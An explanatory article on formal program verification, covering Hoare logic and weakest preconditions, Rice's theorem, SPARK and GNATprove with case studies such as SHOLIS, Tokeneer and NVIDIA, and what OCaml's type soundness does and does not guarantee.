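# What correctness proofs guarantee about software: SPARK, OCaml and the limits of formal verification

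## What a program proof is

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification. A specification here means a precise statement, in logic, of what the program must do. For a sorting routine it might have two clauses: the output is in ascending order, and it contains exactly the items that were in the input. (Leave out the second clause and a routine that always returns an empty list passes.)

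The idea dates back to at least June 1949, when Alan Turing gave a talk in Cambridge. He checked a factorial routine by attaching assertions to points in its flow diagram. He used a diagram because no coding system was well enough known for him to present the routine in full. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) starts the history of the field with that talk.

SPARK and OCaml play different roles in program proofs. SPARK is a subset of the language Ada, designed so that tools can prove properties of programs written in it. OCaml is a general-purpose language whose types rule out some errors. Many proof tools are written in OCaml, and some of them generate OCaml programs.

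### Testing some inputs, proving all of them

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one, while a proof applies to every input the specification covers. The difference is large even for small programs. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to try them all.

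The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives an exception, which Dijkstra himself knew: if a function has finitely many inputs, trying all of them is a proof. This works for a function of one byte but quickly becomes impractical as the input grows.

Program proofs don't make testing redundant. Tony Hoare, who laid much of the groundwork for program proof, came to think he had been wrong to set the two against each other. In *Retrospective* (2009), he described them as mutually supportive ways of gathering evidence. He added that tests work so well because they test the programmer, and people who keep failing them leave the profession.

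### Triples and weakest preconditions

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation that most of the field still uses, now written {P} C {Q}. C is a piece of code, and P (the precondition) and Q (the postcondition) are statements about the values of variables. This triple means that if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. It doesn't cover runs that start with P false.

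Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, showed how to calculate what must be proved about a program. For code C and a postcondition Q that it should achieve, the weakest precondition, wp(C, Q), holds in exactly those starting states from which C is guaranteed to finish with Q true. To prove that C is correct for a given precondition P, it is enough to show that P implies wp(C, Q).

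For an assignment the rule is a single substitution:

wp(x := e, Q) = Q with e put for x

The rule for assigning e to x works backwards from the postcondition Q. After the assignment, x has the value that e had before it, so whatever Q requires of x afterwards must hold of e beforehand. For two statements in sequence, the weakest precondition of the second becomes the postcondition of the first.

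Here is a two-line program for a shop till, with whole numbers throughout:

```
total  := price * count
change := paid - total
```

The postcondition is change ≥ 0. Start from the last line and work up:

- wp(change := paid − total, change ≥ 0) is paid − total ≥ 0.
- wp(total := price × count, paid − total ≥ 0) is paid − price × count ≥ 0.

So we can derive that the program satisfies its postcondition exactly when paid ≥ price × count, that is, when the customer has paid enough.

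Suppose the programmer has given the code a contract, which is a specification attached to one subprogram. It has a precondition that the caller must meet and a postcondition that the subprogram must then deliver. Let the precondition be that price lies between 0 and 5, count lies between 0 and 4, and paid is 20. It remains to prove that these conditions imply paid ≥ price × count. Formulas of this kind, generated from the code and contract, are called verification conditions, and if all of them are true, the code meets its contract. This one is true because the product is at most 20. If paid were 19, it would be false, with price 5 and count 4 as the counterexample. It would also be false if the programmer forgot the lower bounds, since −6 times −4 is 24, and a tester might well never try a negative price.

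The calculation assumed that the machine's multiplication always gives the ordinary arithmetic result. Hoare addressed this assumption in 1969 by describing a toy computer whose only integers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and three ways it might handle a result that is too big. Under the first, 2 × 3 has no result and the program never completes the operation. Under the second, the answer is 3, the largest number available. Under the third, the arithmetic wraps around and the answer is 2. On a wrap-around machine, a customer who pays 2 for goods worth 6 passes the test paid ≥ price × count. A proof therefore needs axioms about arithmetic, and it applies only to machines that satisfy them.

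### Loops, and programs that never finish

Substitution is enough for straight-line code. A loop may run any number of times, and nobody can substitute backwards through an unknown number of rounds. So a person (or sometimes a tool) supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds each time the loop reaches a given point. Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r:

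```
r := x;  q := 0
while y <= r do
    r := r - y;  q := 1 + q
```

The invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0. Each round subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, so r + y × q stays the same. When the loop stops, its condition is false, so r < y. Together, these facts define division with remainder. The argument has the form of a proof by induction, with a base case and a step, so it covers every number of rounds.

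Hoare proved this with no precondition beyond the numbers being nonnegative integers. But if y is 0, each round subtracts nothing, the condition 0 ≤ r stays true, and the program runs forever. The proof is still valid because the triple only describes what is true if the program finishes.

This is the difference between partial correctness (any answer the program gives is right) and total correctness (the program also finishes). Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving termination. Dijkstra built termination into the weakest precondition, and for loops he also required a whole-number quantity that decreases on every iteration and cannot go below zero. Jackson's (2018) lecture slides on SPARK, *Spark verification features*, give the same division algorithm with a contract that requires the divisor to be greater than 0. With that precondition, the remainder decreases by at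 least one on every iteration and never becomes negative, so the loop must stop.

Leroy recounts that in 1949 Turing asked the programmer to show that a program terminates by naming a quantity that decreases continually and reaches zero when the machine stops. For the factorial routine, Turing gave 2^80(n − r) + 2^40(r − s) + k, where n is the input, r and s are the counters of two nested loops, and k is the number of the current position in the flow diagram. He also pointed out that such a quantity can serve as an upper bound on the running time.

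A specification that doesn't require termination can be very easy to satisfy. Lampson (2021), in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, treats partial correctness as a case of "safety", meaning that nothing bad ever happens, and notes that code which does nothing satisfies every safety specification. But he also finds "eventually" a weak promise in practice. A user wants the result within two seconds, and a proof of termination alone doesn't rule out a wait of two centuries.

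### What Rice's theorem forbids

No tool can take any program and any specification and always determine correctly whether the program meets the specification. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it.

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, which Turing had already shown to be unsolvable. No algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect detector for programs that square their input. Take any program A and build a new program that first runs A, then returns the square of its own input. The new program is a squaring program exactly when A halts. The detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The same construction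 works for sorting, never dividing by zero, and nearly any other property worth verifying.

The theorem rules out a procedure that is always right, always finishes and handles every program. The obstacle disappears if any one of these requirements is dropped, so the theorem does not make program proof hopeless in general, as people sometimes think. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Proving Program Termination*, still require every verdict to be correct but allow the tool to return "unknown". A verification tool is sound if it never accepts a false claim, even if it often returns "unknown".

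The theorem also doesn't prevent a person from proving one particular program correct, as with the division loop above, especially if the program was written with the proof in mind. Once somebody has written a proof out in full, checking that each step follows from earlier ones by a rule is mechanical. The programmer supplies the invariant, which no algorithm can always find. Dijkstra called this part "invention". He presented his calculus as a help with programming and did not suggest that everybody should derive every program this way.

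### Three routes to a proof

**Contracts with an SMT solver.** The programmer writes contracts and loop invariants in the source text. A tool computes the verification conditions and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether many such formulas are true but may answer "unknown". In SPARK, this tool is GNATprove. According to AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts*, GNATprove verifies a contract when it analyses the subprogram's body and assumes the contract when it analyses the callers.

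Jackson illustrates this with a small example. A procedure Increment adds one to X and requires X to be below the largest integer. Another procedure, Add2, calls Increment twice and requires X to be at least two below the largest integer. The tool can approve the second call only if Increment also has a postcondition stating that X went up by one. Without it, the proof of Add2 must cover every possible value of X after the first call. The programmer has to write more contracts, but the tool can then handle a large program one subprogram at a time.

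**Type systems.** A type checker gives each expression a type, such as "integer" or "list of strings", and rejects programs whose types clash. Lampson counts type safety as a specification, though a very partial one. The checking is fast, fully automatic and needs little from the programmer, but in an ordinary type system it establishes fairly little about what a function computes. A function that sorts a list of integers has the type "list of integers to list of integers", as does one that ignores its input and returns an empty list. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the checker because it examines the program's form rather than its behaviour, so it will reject some programs that would have run without trouble.

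A proof assistant is a program in which people write proofs that the machine checks step by step. In *QED at Large*, Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020) restrict the term to tools that produce a proof object which can be checked by a small kernel, the part that accepts or rejects the finished proof. Their example is a program that decides whether a string matches a pattern such as `a*b` (any number of a's, then one b). They first define in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) what it means for a string to match. They then write a function whose type requires it to return the right verdict for every pattern and string, and prove that it does. Finally, they use extraction, which automatically translates the proved program into an ordinary language, in this case OCaml.

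They acknowledge that their definition of matching may contain mistakes, so they connect it to a theory of regular languages that others had built in Rocq. They also suggest running the extracted program on a few strings where the right answer is obvious.

The routes overlap. In Rocq and Lean, a type can state a complete specification, so the type checker also checks the proof. F* combines types this expressive with an SMT solver.

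| System | What it is | Main route | What does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK | Subset of Ada | Contracts | SMT solvers |
| Dafny | Language designed for verification | Contracts | SMT solver |
| Verus | Verifier for programs in Rust | Contracts, with help from Rust's types | SMT solver, Rust compiler |
| F* | Functional language with very expressive types | Types and contracts together | Type checker with SMT solver |
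| OCaml | General-purpose language | Types | Compiler's type checker |
| Rocq | Proof assistant | Written proofs, then extraction | Kernel |
| Lean | Proof assistant and programming language | Written proofs | Kernel |

A SPARK programmer can write a postcondition and have GNATprove try to prove it for every input. OCaml is not a verification language in this sense, because its compiler has no equivalent feature. An OCaml programmer can write an assertion, but the program evaluates it during execution, only on that run's input. When someone describes an OCaml program as "verified" beyond its types, the proof came from another tool.

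### The form of the guarantee

Whichever route produced it, the result has the same form: *if the assumptions hold, this code meets this specification.*

Hoare stated from the start that his method depends on two conditions. People must be able to describe their intentions rigorously as assertions about values, and the implementation of the language must conform to the axioms used in the proof. He hoped that others would also prove the compiler and the hardware correct, so that confidence would be limited only by "the reliability of the electronics". Turing's proof also depends on a condition. His routine gives the factorial only if the result is less than 2^40, a limit he remarked that he had ignored.

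GNATprove's proofs depend on assumptions, which the SPARK manual lists in full. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* goes through that list item by item to give evidence that software built by the company's process satisfies each one.

A program can have a valid guarantee of this form and still behave wrongly, for three reasons. First, the specification may be wrong or too weak. In the till program, change ≥ 0 also holds if the till keeps everybody's change and always returns 0. Hoare's *Retrospective* states plainly that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification itself. Second, the tools may be at fault, if the prover accepts a false formula or the compiler mistranslates a correct program. These tools belong to the trusted computing base, which is everything that has not been proved correct but must work correctly for the proof to apply to the running program.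 Third, the program's surroundings may differ from what the proof assumed. Other code may call the subprogram without meeting its precondition, or the note reader may take a 5 for a 50, in which case the till calculates the change from the wrong amount.

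## SPARK and the case for designing a language around proof

SPARK is one of the few programming languages designed with proof in mind. Its designers hold that proof becomes ordinary engineering once a language leaves out the features that make proof hard. Chapman, Dross and colleagues (2024) make this case most fully in *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, though they work on SPARK themselves and so have a stake in the answer. They want verdicts to hold for every compiler and target machine, and they want false alarms to be rare enough for working programmers to tolerate, but these two goals are in tension.

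SPARK began in the mid-1980s at the University of Southampton, where a team had had modest success verifying programs in a subset of Pascal. C dominated systems programming, but C programs depend on pointers, which the verification tools of the day couldn't handle, so the team chose Ada. An Ada package has a public interface and a separate body, and the interface is an obvious place for contracts. Ada programmers also declare number types with ranges that fit the problem, such as 0 to 4 for the count in the till program above. The type then includes the lower bound that somebody might forget to put in a precondition.

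In the early 1990s the Eurofighter Typhoon programme chose SPARK for all its systems in Risk Class 1. Provers and computers were still weak, so the programme began with only the language subset and an automatic analysis of information flow. Contracts were then written as special comments, which the Ada compiler ignored.

When Ada 2012 made contracts part of the language, the SPARK team redesigned the subset around them and built a new analyser, GNATprove, on the front end of the GNAT compiler. AdaCore, the company that sells both tools, measured the work against five conditions that Airbus had set for adopting a formal method. According to AdaCore's *Project Hi-Lite Wrap-up* (2013), one condition was usability by "normal" engineers on "normal" computers. The redesigned language was released as SPARK 2014. Its contracts are executable, so a programmer can compile them into the program and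 test them like any other code.

### What the language leaves out

The assignment rule in the previous section substitutes e for x and leaves everything else unchanged. This is valid only if evaluating e changes nothing and assigning to x changes only x, and most languages guarantee neither.

Functions in SPARK have no side effects, so a prover can treat them as mathematical functions and a contract can call them safely. This rules out a function Next_Ticket that adds one to a counter and returns the new value. With such a function, Next_Ticket − Next_Ticket would be 1 or −1 instead of 0, depending on which call ran first. A programmer who wants to change the counter writes a procedure, and a procedure call is a separate statement that cannot appear inside an expression.

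Aliasing means that two names refer to the same memory. Suppose a procedure subtracts 10 from From and adds 10 to To. Reasoning by substitution, we would conclude that From ends up 10 lower, which is wrong if the caller passes the same account twice. The result can even depend on whether the compiler copies the accounts or passes them by reference. GNATprove rejects such calls, and when the code has no pointers, it can find them by comparing the names at each call.

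That comparison fails for pointers, since two pointers with different names may lead to the same data. SPARK had no pointers until 2019, when the team added them under an ownership rule like Rust's. Each piece of data has one owner at a time, and assigning a pointer to another variable transfers ownership. GNATprove can then treat a pointer as either null or the data itself, and Chapman and colleagues report that the resulting verification conditions are not especially hard to prove. Under this rule, programmers can build simple lists and trees, but not doubly linked lists, in which two pointers lead to the same cell. Even a loop that walks along a list has to borrow the list first, and the program cannot use the original until the borrowing ends.

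The last restriction concerns data flow. A subprogram can declare which global variables it reads and writes, and which outputs depend on which inputs. Any variable not listed as written keeps its value through a call, so what the prover had established about it is still true. GNATprove checks these declarations against the code and checks that every variable has a value before the program reads it.

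In the 1990s, SPARK banned much more, including recursion, generics (code written once for many types) and concurrent tasks. It has since allowed all of these in some form as the tools improved.

### From source text to verdict

GNATprove is several programs in a row. The first, gnat2why, translates SPARK into WhyML, a small intermediate language with simpler types and control flow. Generating verification conditions directly from SPARK would be a huge amount of work, according to Jackson (2023), in *The GNATprove tool for SPARK and other similar tools*. The second program, gnatwhy3, computes the conditions from the WhyML text and passes them to SMT solvers, mainly Alt-Ergo, cvc5 and Z3. (Alt-Ergo and the Why3 platform behind WhyML are OCaml programs.)

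Some conditions come from contracts that the programmer wrote. Many more come from the rules of Ada, which require a check wherever a run-time error could occur. Even a short statement can need several checks. AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* gives the example of assigning P / Q to element I + J of an array of nonnegative numbers. I + J can overflow or fall outside the array, Q can be 0, and P / Q can be negative. The division can also overflow, but only when P is the lowest integer and Q is −1, because the range of machine integers extends one further below zero than above it.

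Where a compiler normally turns each check into code that raises an exception on failure, GNATprove turns it into a formula. It splits the formula at each "and", then tries one solver after another on the pieces. In one mode, it also splits any unproved pieces by the paths that lead to the check, so the two branches of an if-statement become separate problems. GNATprove prepares the formulas to suit each solver's strengths. It gives Alt-Ergo all machine integers as mathematical integers, but gives cvc5 and Z3 some of them as strings of bits.

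### A midpoint function, wrong and right

A binary search repeatedly needs a position between a lower bound L and an upper bound H. Here is a contract for a function that supplies one:

```ada
function Midpoint (L, H : Natural) return Natural
  with Pre  => L <= H,
       Post => Midpoint'Result in L .. H;
```

Natural is Ada's type for whole numbers from 0 up to the largest integer, which is 2^31 − 1 here. In the simplified WhyML notation of Jackson's slides, the contract becomes:

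```
let midpoint (l: int) (h: int)
  requires { l >= 0 /\ l <= 2147483647 }
  requires { h >= 0 /\ h <= 2147483647 }
  requires { l <= h }
  returns  { r -> l <= r /\ r <= h }
```

The sign /\ means "and". The type int stands for unbounded mathematical integers, so the machine's limits have to appear as explicit conditions.

The obvious body returns (L + H) / 2, and a less obvious one returns L + (H − L) / 2. Division drops the remainder. For each body, the three "requires" lines must imply every formula in its column:

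| Check | (L + H) / 2 | L + (H − L) / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction stays in range | (no subtraction) | −2^31 ≤ H − L ≤ 2^31 − 1: true |
| Addition stays in range | −2^31 ≤ L + H ≤ 2^31 − 1: **false** | −2^31 ≤ L + (H − L) / 2 ≤ 2^31 − 1: true |
| Divisor is not zero | 2 ≠ 0: true | 2 ≠ 0: true |
| Result is a Natural | 0 ≤ (L + H) / 2 ≤ 2^31 − 1: true | 0 ≤ L + (H − L) / 2 ≤ 2^31 − 1: true |
| Postcondition | L ≤ (L + H) / 2 ≤ H: true | L ≤ L + (H − L) / 2 ≤ H: true |

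The first body is algebraically correct, but its sum can overflow. If L ≤ H, then L + H lies between 2L and 2H, so half of it lies between L and H. When L and H are both 2^30, however, the precondition holds and the sum is 2^31, one more than the largest value the integer type can hold. The program stops with an exception if run-time checks are on. If they are off and the machine wraps around, the sum becomes −2^31 and the computed "midpoint" is −2^30. A tester who searches only a few thousand items will never see this overflow.

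The second body never computes the large sum. Since 0 ≤ L ≤ H, the difference H − L lies between 0 and H. Half the difference lies between 0 and H − L, and adding L gives a number between L and H. This argument covers every formula in the right-hand column except 2 ≠ 0. For L = H = 2^30, the difference is 0 and the answer is 2^30.

The programmer could also satisfy the tool by keeping (L + H) / 2 and adding the precondition L <= Integer'Last - H, which callers would then have to meet. (Writing it as L + H <= Integer'Last would trigger another error message, because GNATprove also checks contracts for overflow.) Or the programmer could insert a "pragma Assume" with the same inequality. GNATprove accepts this as true without trying to prove it, so all the checks would pass, but the function would still fail for 2^30.

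The contract itself also deserves a second look. A body that simply returns L satisfies it. To insist on the middle, one could add this to the postcondition:

```ada
(H - Midpoint'Result) - (Midpoint'Result - L) in 0 .. 1
```

The distance up to H may now exceed the distance down to L by at most 1, and for any L and H exactly one result qualifies.

### Why a check may stay unproved although the code is right

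GNATprove reported a real error in the first midpoint function, but it may also report an unproved check in a program that has no error. The conditions it must prove are in first-order logic with arithmetic, which no algorithm can decide in general, so a solver may stop without an answer or keep running. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* lists six explanations for an unproved check. The code may be wrong, or the assertion may be. The tool may lack a fact that nobody wrote down, or its model of the language may be too coarse. The solver may need more time, or it may be unable to find the proof.

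AdaCore's tutorial has an example of a proof that fails because a fact is missing. A procedure is meant to increase X whenever X is below a limit C, a variable that starts at 100. The code adds 10 whenever X is below 90, which is correct for a limit of 100. GNATprove reports a counterexample in which C is 0 and X goes from 0 to 10. The programmer never meant C to change but hadn't declared it constant. Doing so is enough for the proof to succeed.

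The tutorial's other example fails because of a limitation in the solvers themselves. A function computes the greatest common divisor of A and B by repeated subtraction, and its postcondition requires the result to divide both. When A is larger, the solvers can prove that the result divides A − B and B, but not that it divides A. A person can see this easily, because if A − B is k times the result and B is m times the result, then A is (k + m) times the result. AdaCore tried all three solvers with a time limit of one minute, but none could prove it, because solvers are poor at multiplying and dividing unknowns.

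The programmer can help by stating the missing step as a lemma. In SPARK, a lemma is a procedure that does nothing, whose precondition states the premises and whose postcondition states the conclusion. GNATprove proves the lemma once and can then use its conclusion wherever the program calls the lemma. Lemmas are ghost code, which the compiler leaves out of the finished program.

Proving full functional correctness can require a lot of ghost code. Chapman and colleagues report as much ghost code as ordinary code for a sorting algorithm, and five times as much for a library of red-black trees (a kind of balanced search tree). The proofs are also fragile. When only one solver can prove a condition, a small change to the code or a new version of the tool may break the proof, and somebody has to repair it. This is the weakest point in the claim that proof has become routine, and the SPARK team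 expect proof of full functional correctness to remain hard for the foreseeable future.

### Five levels, from Stone to Platinum

Their answer is that most software doesn't need it. A team can choose how much to prove, and AdaCore's guidance names five levels:

| Level | What the tools establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK subset | Uninitialised variables, run-time errors, wrong results |
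| Bronze | Every variable has a value before use, no harmful aliasing exists, and data flows as declared | Run-time errors, wrong results |
| Silver | In addition, no overflow, division by zero, index out of range or similar run-time error can occur | Whether the results are right |
| Gold | In addition, the code has the key properties that the team wrote as contracts | Every property that nobody wrote down |
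| Platinum | Every subprogram meets a full specification of its outputs | Whether that specification is what people wanted |

The body (L + H) / 2 can reach Bronze but not Silver. A body that returns L reaches Gold under the first contract, but Platinum requires proving the longer postcondition.

Chapman and colleagues now treat Silver as the default minimum. It takes comparatively little effort, since the verification conditions come from the rules of Ada and the programmer doesn't need to specify what the program is meant to do. Testing can hardly establish the absence of run-time errors in nontrivial programs. Their largest example is iFACTS, a set of tools for British air traffic controllers that went into service in November 2011. It has more than 200,000 lines of SPARK, and the proof that it has no run-time errors involved over 120,000 verification conditions.

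A program proved to SPARK's Silver level can still run out of memory and stop with an exception called Storage_Error. AdaCore doesn't mention this in its sales material, where it advertises that SPARK proves run-time errors impossible. GNATprove gives no messages about it, so developers have to work out separately how much memory the program needs.

At Gold, a team picks the most important properties to prove, such as that an alarm sounds when a sensor reading leaves its safe range. Platinum is only for the most critical code. Chapman and colleagues suggest that teams who reach Platinum might cut back on functional unit tests.

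### SHOLIS: proof against testing

The best figures on what proof finds are old and come from SHOLIS, a system that warns Royal Navy ships' crews when conditions exceed the limits for a helicopter to take off or land. King, Hammond and colleagues published the project's records in 2000 in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* Three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which wrote the software and owned the SPARK tools.

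The program had 27,000 lines of Ada declarations and statements, 54,000 lines of flow annotations and 20,000 lines of proof annotations. The tools generated about 9,000 verification conditions, of which 5,900 concerned run-time errors and 3,100 concerned functional and safety properties. An automatic simplifier proved 6,800 of them, and engineers proved nearly all the rest with an interactive tool. The project took 19 person-years, about 7 percent of which was spent producing the proofs.

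Proof was most useful before any code was written. The team had written the specification in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic, and proved properties of it. This uncovered 50 faults in a document that two teams had already reviewed. Over the same period and with similar effort, people writing test cases from the document found four. King and colleagues think proof found more because it requires a deeper understanding of the text. The people doing the proofs found some of the faults by noticing that the Z text was precise but wrong, rather than through a failed proof.

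The record for code proof is more mixed. In a mailing-list post answered by Ladkin (2016) in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, David Mentré ranks the phases by faults found per unit of effort. Specification proof comes first, followed by system validation tests, integration tests, code proof and acceptance tests, with unit tests last. The University of Texas at Austin's *SHOLIS Analysis* points out that testing found most of the bugs in absolute numbers.

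King and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Much of the unit testing came before the code proof, so the easy faults had already gone. Nobody had graded the faults by severity, and there were only 330, all from a single project. Most of the faults that code proof found were run-time errors in very unlikely circumstances. One was serious, because a path through the program broke an invariant on which the safety argument depended. Once the developer understood the fault, pressing a few buttons on the test installation put the system into a plainly invalid state. Tests found mistakes in two small but critical calculations with fractional numbers, which proof could not detect because SPARK's model of arithmetic was too coarse to capture rounding errors.

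The proofs also didn't fully cover the top or bottom of the system. One procedure in the middle had a 315-line postcondition, and a full postcondition for the scheduler above it would have been at least ten times longer, so the team proved only selected safety properties of the scheduler. The device drivers at the bottom had no formal specification.

### Tokeneer: how many defects?

Tokeneer controls the door to a secure room by checking a visitor's smart card and fingerprint. The US National Security Agency (NSA) paid Praxis to rebuild one component as a test of its methods. The core came to 9,939 lines, the whole job took 260 person-days, and Barnes, Chapman and colleagues (2006), in *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software*, reported zero defects after delivery. SPRE, an independent testing company, simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks. It logged two failures within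 the scope of the trial, both omissions from the user manual. People from Praxis, the NSA and SPRE co-wrote the paper, so all three parties were reporting on their own work.

The NSA released the code in 2008, and the number of known defects rose. *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (Barnes, 2011) lists five in the core. Two are harmless in the present code and three are potential security weaknesses. Newer tools, on their strictest settings, would have detected one of the three. Proving the security properties that the team had left unproved would have revealed another. For the third, Barnes suggests a simpler method, which is to check which parts of the code the tests had exercised.

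Other counts differ. AdaCore's *Tokeneer* page gives four defects since delivery, while *Bursting the formal methods bubble* (Jones, 2017) cites an analysis that found 20 new problems, half of which could lead to system failure. The figures may not cover the same code, since Praxis wrote the supporting software without proof. Jones also suggests that the early count was low because very few people ever used the program in earnest. That seems fair, since a count of zero means little for software that nobody depends on. But five is still a low number for 10,000 lines that people have spent years checking for mistakes.

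The productivity figure of 38 lines a day has weaker support. *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008) criticises a passage of code that writes out each log file's name separately. Changing the name or location takes 17 edits. The repetition also inflates the line count, and it does not prevent the code from being proved correct.

Years later AdaCore returned to the program with the new tools. Moy reports in *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* that a translated version had 234 unproved checks, which changes to the code and contracts reduced to 39. People justified those 39 by hand. Most concerned text that Ada generates from a value. Such text is always short, but GNATprove had no rule to that effect. AdaCore also planted four vulnerabilities in the code, including a back door and a buffer overflow, and GNATprove detected all four. Because AdaCore chose the vulnerabilities, the demonstration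 shows what the tool can catch but doesn't establish a detection rate.

SHOLIS and Tokeneer do not establish how widely the method can be applied. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) list the questions a prospective user asks: how large a system formal verification can handle, what special training the team needs, and what it costs. SHOLIS's proof engineers were experienced mathematicians and software engineers who had worked with formal methods for years. Barnes and colleagues themselves asked whether anyone but the professionals at Praxis could follow the process.

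### NVIDIA and the assumptions behind GNATprove

The chip maker NVIDIA is the SPARK team's main recent example of a company outside that group. Chapman and colleagues place its work at the Gold level. NVIDIA has also published its development process, which refers to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and shows how much work people must still do around a proof.

NVIDIA's *Software Unit Verification Checklists* mark each item as fully automated, automatable or manual. At least one person other than the author must review every fragment of a software unit. Platinum removes some of the manual items, such as the check that requirements in ordinary prose are unambiguous. Even at Platinum, reviewers must manually confirm that a natural-language comment explains each formal requirement, and that the requirements include every relevant constraint from the hardware's documentation.

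NVIDIA assigns each of GNATprove's listed assumptions, as they stood in May 2024 for SPARK 24.1, to a reviewer, a tool or the designers of the wider system. These are some of the most important:

| GNATprove assumes that | How NVIDIA's process secures it |
|---|---|
| Every hand-written justification of an unproved check is right | Peer review |
| Values read from certain memory addresses outside the program's control are valid for their type | GNATprove issues a warning, and people review each warning that a developer suppresses |
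| Memory never runs out | Tools forbid heap allocation in subprograms that must return, and separate steps check stack use |
| Floating-point arithmetic follows the IEEE-754 standard | A tool rule bans floating-point numbers altogether |
| The compiler and GNATprove use the same settings | Both read them from one project file |
| Ada code outside the SPARK subset keeps its contracts and respects those of the SPARK code it calls | Peer review |
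| Code in other languages does the same | The system's architects take responsibility |
| Concurrent tasks that GNATprove cannot see do not interfere with each other's data | The system's architects take responsibility |
| Units that depend on each other in a circle go through analysis together | An automatic check for circular dependencies |

The second row matters because GNATprove does not model invalid values. If a sensor delivers a bit pattern that does not represent any value of the type, every proof that involves that value is void. The rows on other code show a weakness of proving one subprogram at a time. GNATprove checks that SPARK callers respect L <= H before they call Midpoint, but someone has to check callers written in C by reading their code.

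SPARK's designers forbade language features that are difficult to reason about, and NVIDIA goes a step further by also forbidding floating-point numbers. This works for programs that can do without fractions. A team that needs them has to make sure that the compiler, operating system and hardware all follow the floating-point standard.

All of these depend on assumptions about the compiler, linker and processor. In *SPARK*, a newsgroup post from his time on the SPARK team at Praxis, Chapman (2010) called concerns about these assumptions valid but reported that the assumptions held up for customers with real commercial compilers and processors. On SHOLIS, the team found one compiler bug, which was in the optimiser, and they switched the optimiser off.

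## OCaml and the case for types and proof assistants

The SPARK team took an imperative language and removed whatever made proof hard. The functional-programming school instead builds programs from mathematical functions, which return the same result for the same argument and change nothing else. The school holds that such programs need little preparation before someone can prove things about them, and that the type checker has already proved something about each one with no extra work.

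Charguéraud, Filliâtre and colleagues, in *GOSPEL*, observe that most constructs of a functional language have a direct counterpart in logic. Here is an OCaml function that joins two lists (the sign :: puts an item on the front of a list):

```ocaml
let rec append xs ys =
  match xs with
  | [] -> ys
  | x :: rest -> x :: append rest ys
```

The last two lines are also equations that we can use directly in a proof, for example to show that the joined list is as long as xs and ys together. If xs is empty, the result is ys, so its length is 0 plus the length of ys. Otherwise, the result has one more item than append rest ys. If the claim is true for the shorter list rest, the result's length is 1 plus the length of rest plus the length of ys, which equals the length of xs plus the length of ys. This proof by induction has the same two cases as the program and involves no reasoning about memory,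 aliasing or the order of execution.

This gets harder when programmers write for speed. *Practical Deductive Verification of OCaml Programs (Extended Version)* (Pereira, 2024) gives the example of a function that merges two sorted lists, collecting its results in a third list as it runs. The function's precondition has to specify how the third list relates to the other two, so it is effectively a loop invariant.

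Types can also say more than "list of integers to list of integers". A sorting function that works for items of any type has the result type 'a list, where 'a stands for the unknown type. Code that doesn't know what 'a is cannot make up a new item, so every item in the output came from the input. That is part of what a sorting specification requires, and the compiler works it out without any annotation. (The function may still lose items or repeat them.)

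Robin Milner and his colleagues designed ML, OCaml's ancestor, in the 1970s for programming a proof assistant called LCF. LCF had a type for theorems, and only a few functions, which applied the rules of logic, could create values of that type. The type checker enforced this restriction, so bugs in the rest of the system could not produce a theorem that had not been derived using those rules. HOL Light, a proof assistant written in OCaml, still works this way.

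### What type soundness guarantees

A language is type-sound if no program that passes the type checker ever applies an operation to a value of the wrong kind, such as calling a number as if it were a function. The usual proof shows that each step of execution turns a well-typed program into another well-typed program, and that a well-typed program has finished, has raised an exception or can take another step. By induction, execution never reaches an operation on a value of the wrong kind.

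In OCaml, type mismatches and memory corruption cannot occur unless the program uses a feature that bypasses the type system, according to Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. They list array accesses without bounds checks, marshaling (turning values into bytes and back), calls to C functions, and the module Obj, which gives direct access to memory.

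Nobody has proved type soundness for all of OCaml, because the language has no complete mathematical definition. In *Formal Semantics and Program Logics for a Fragment of OCaml*, Seassau, Yoon and colleagues (2025) define a sequential fragment in Rocq as what they call a first step. They leave out concurrency and also the type system, since defining the type system would be a "formidable task". The guarantee for full OCaml therefore rests on theorems about smaller languages of the same family and on long use.

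Even where it applies, plenty can still go wrong in a program that passes the checker:

| What can happen | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uncaught exception | Taking the first item of an empty list | The program stops |
| Non-termination | `let rec f x = f x`, then a call of f | The program runs forever |
| Integer wrap-around | Adding 1 to the largest integer | A negative number, with no error |
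| Unsafe cast | `Obj.magic`, which gives a value any type | Possibly a crash or corrupted memory |
| Data race (OCaml 5) | Two parallel threads each add 1 to a counter | The counter may go up by only 1 |

Data races became possible in OCaml in 2022, when OCaml 5 let a program run on several processor cores at once. Unlike in C, where a race can have any effect, a race in OCaml doesn't corrupt memory. It can still make the program compute a wrong answer, perhaps only once in a million runs.

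SPARK's Silver level rules out the cases in the first and third rows, at least for run-time errors. In OCaml, dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array raises an exception, so the program stops before it damages anything. The difference matters most in systems such as flight controllers, where stopping is a failure.

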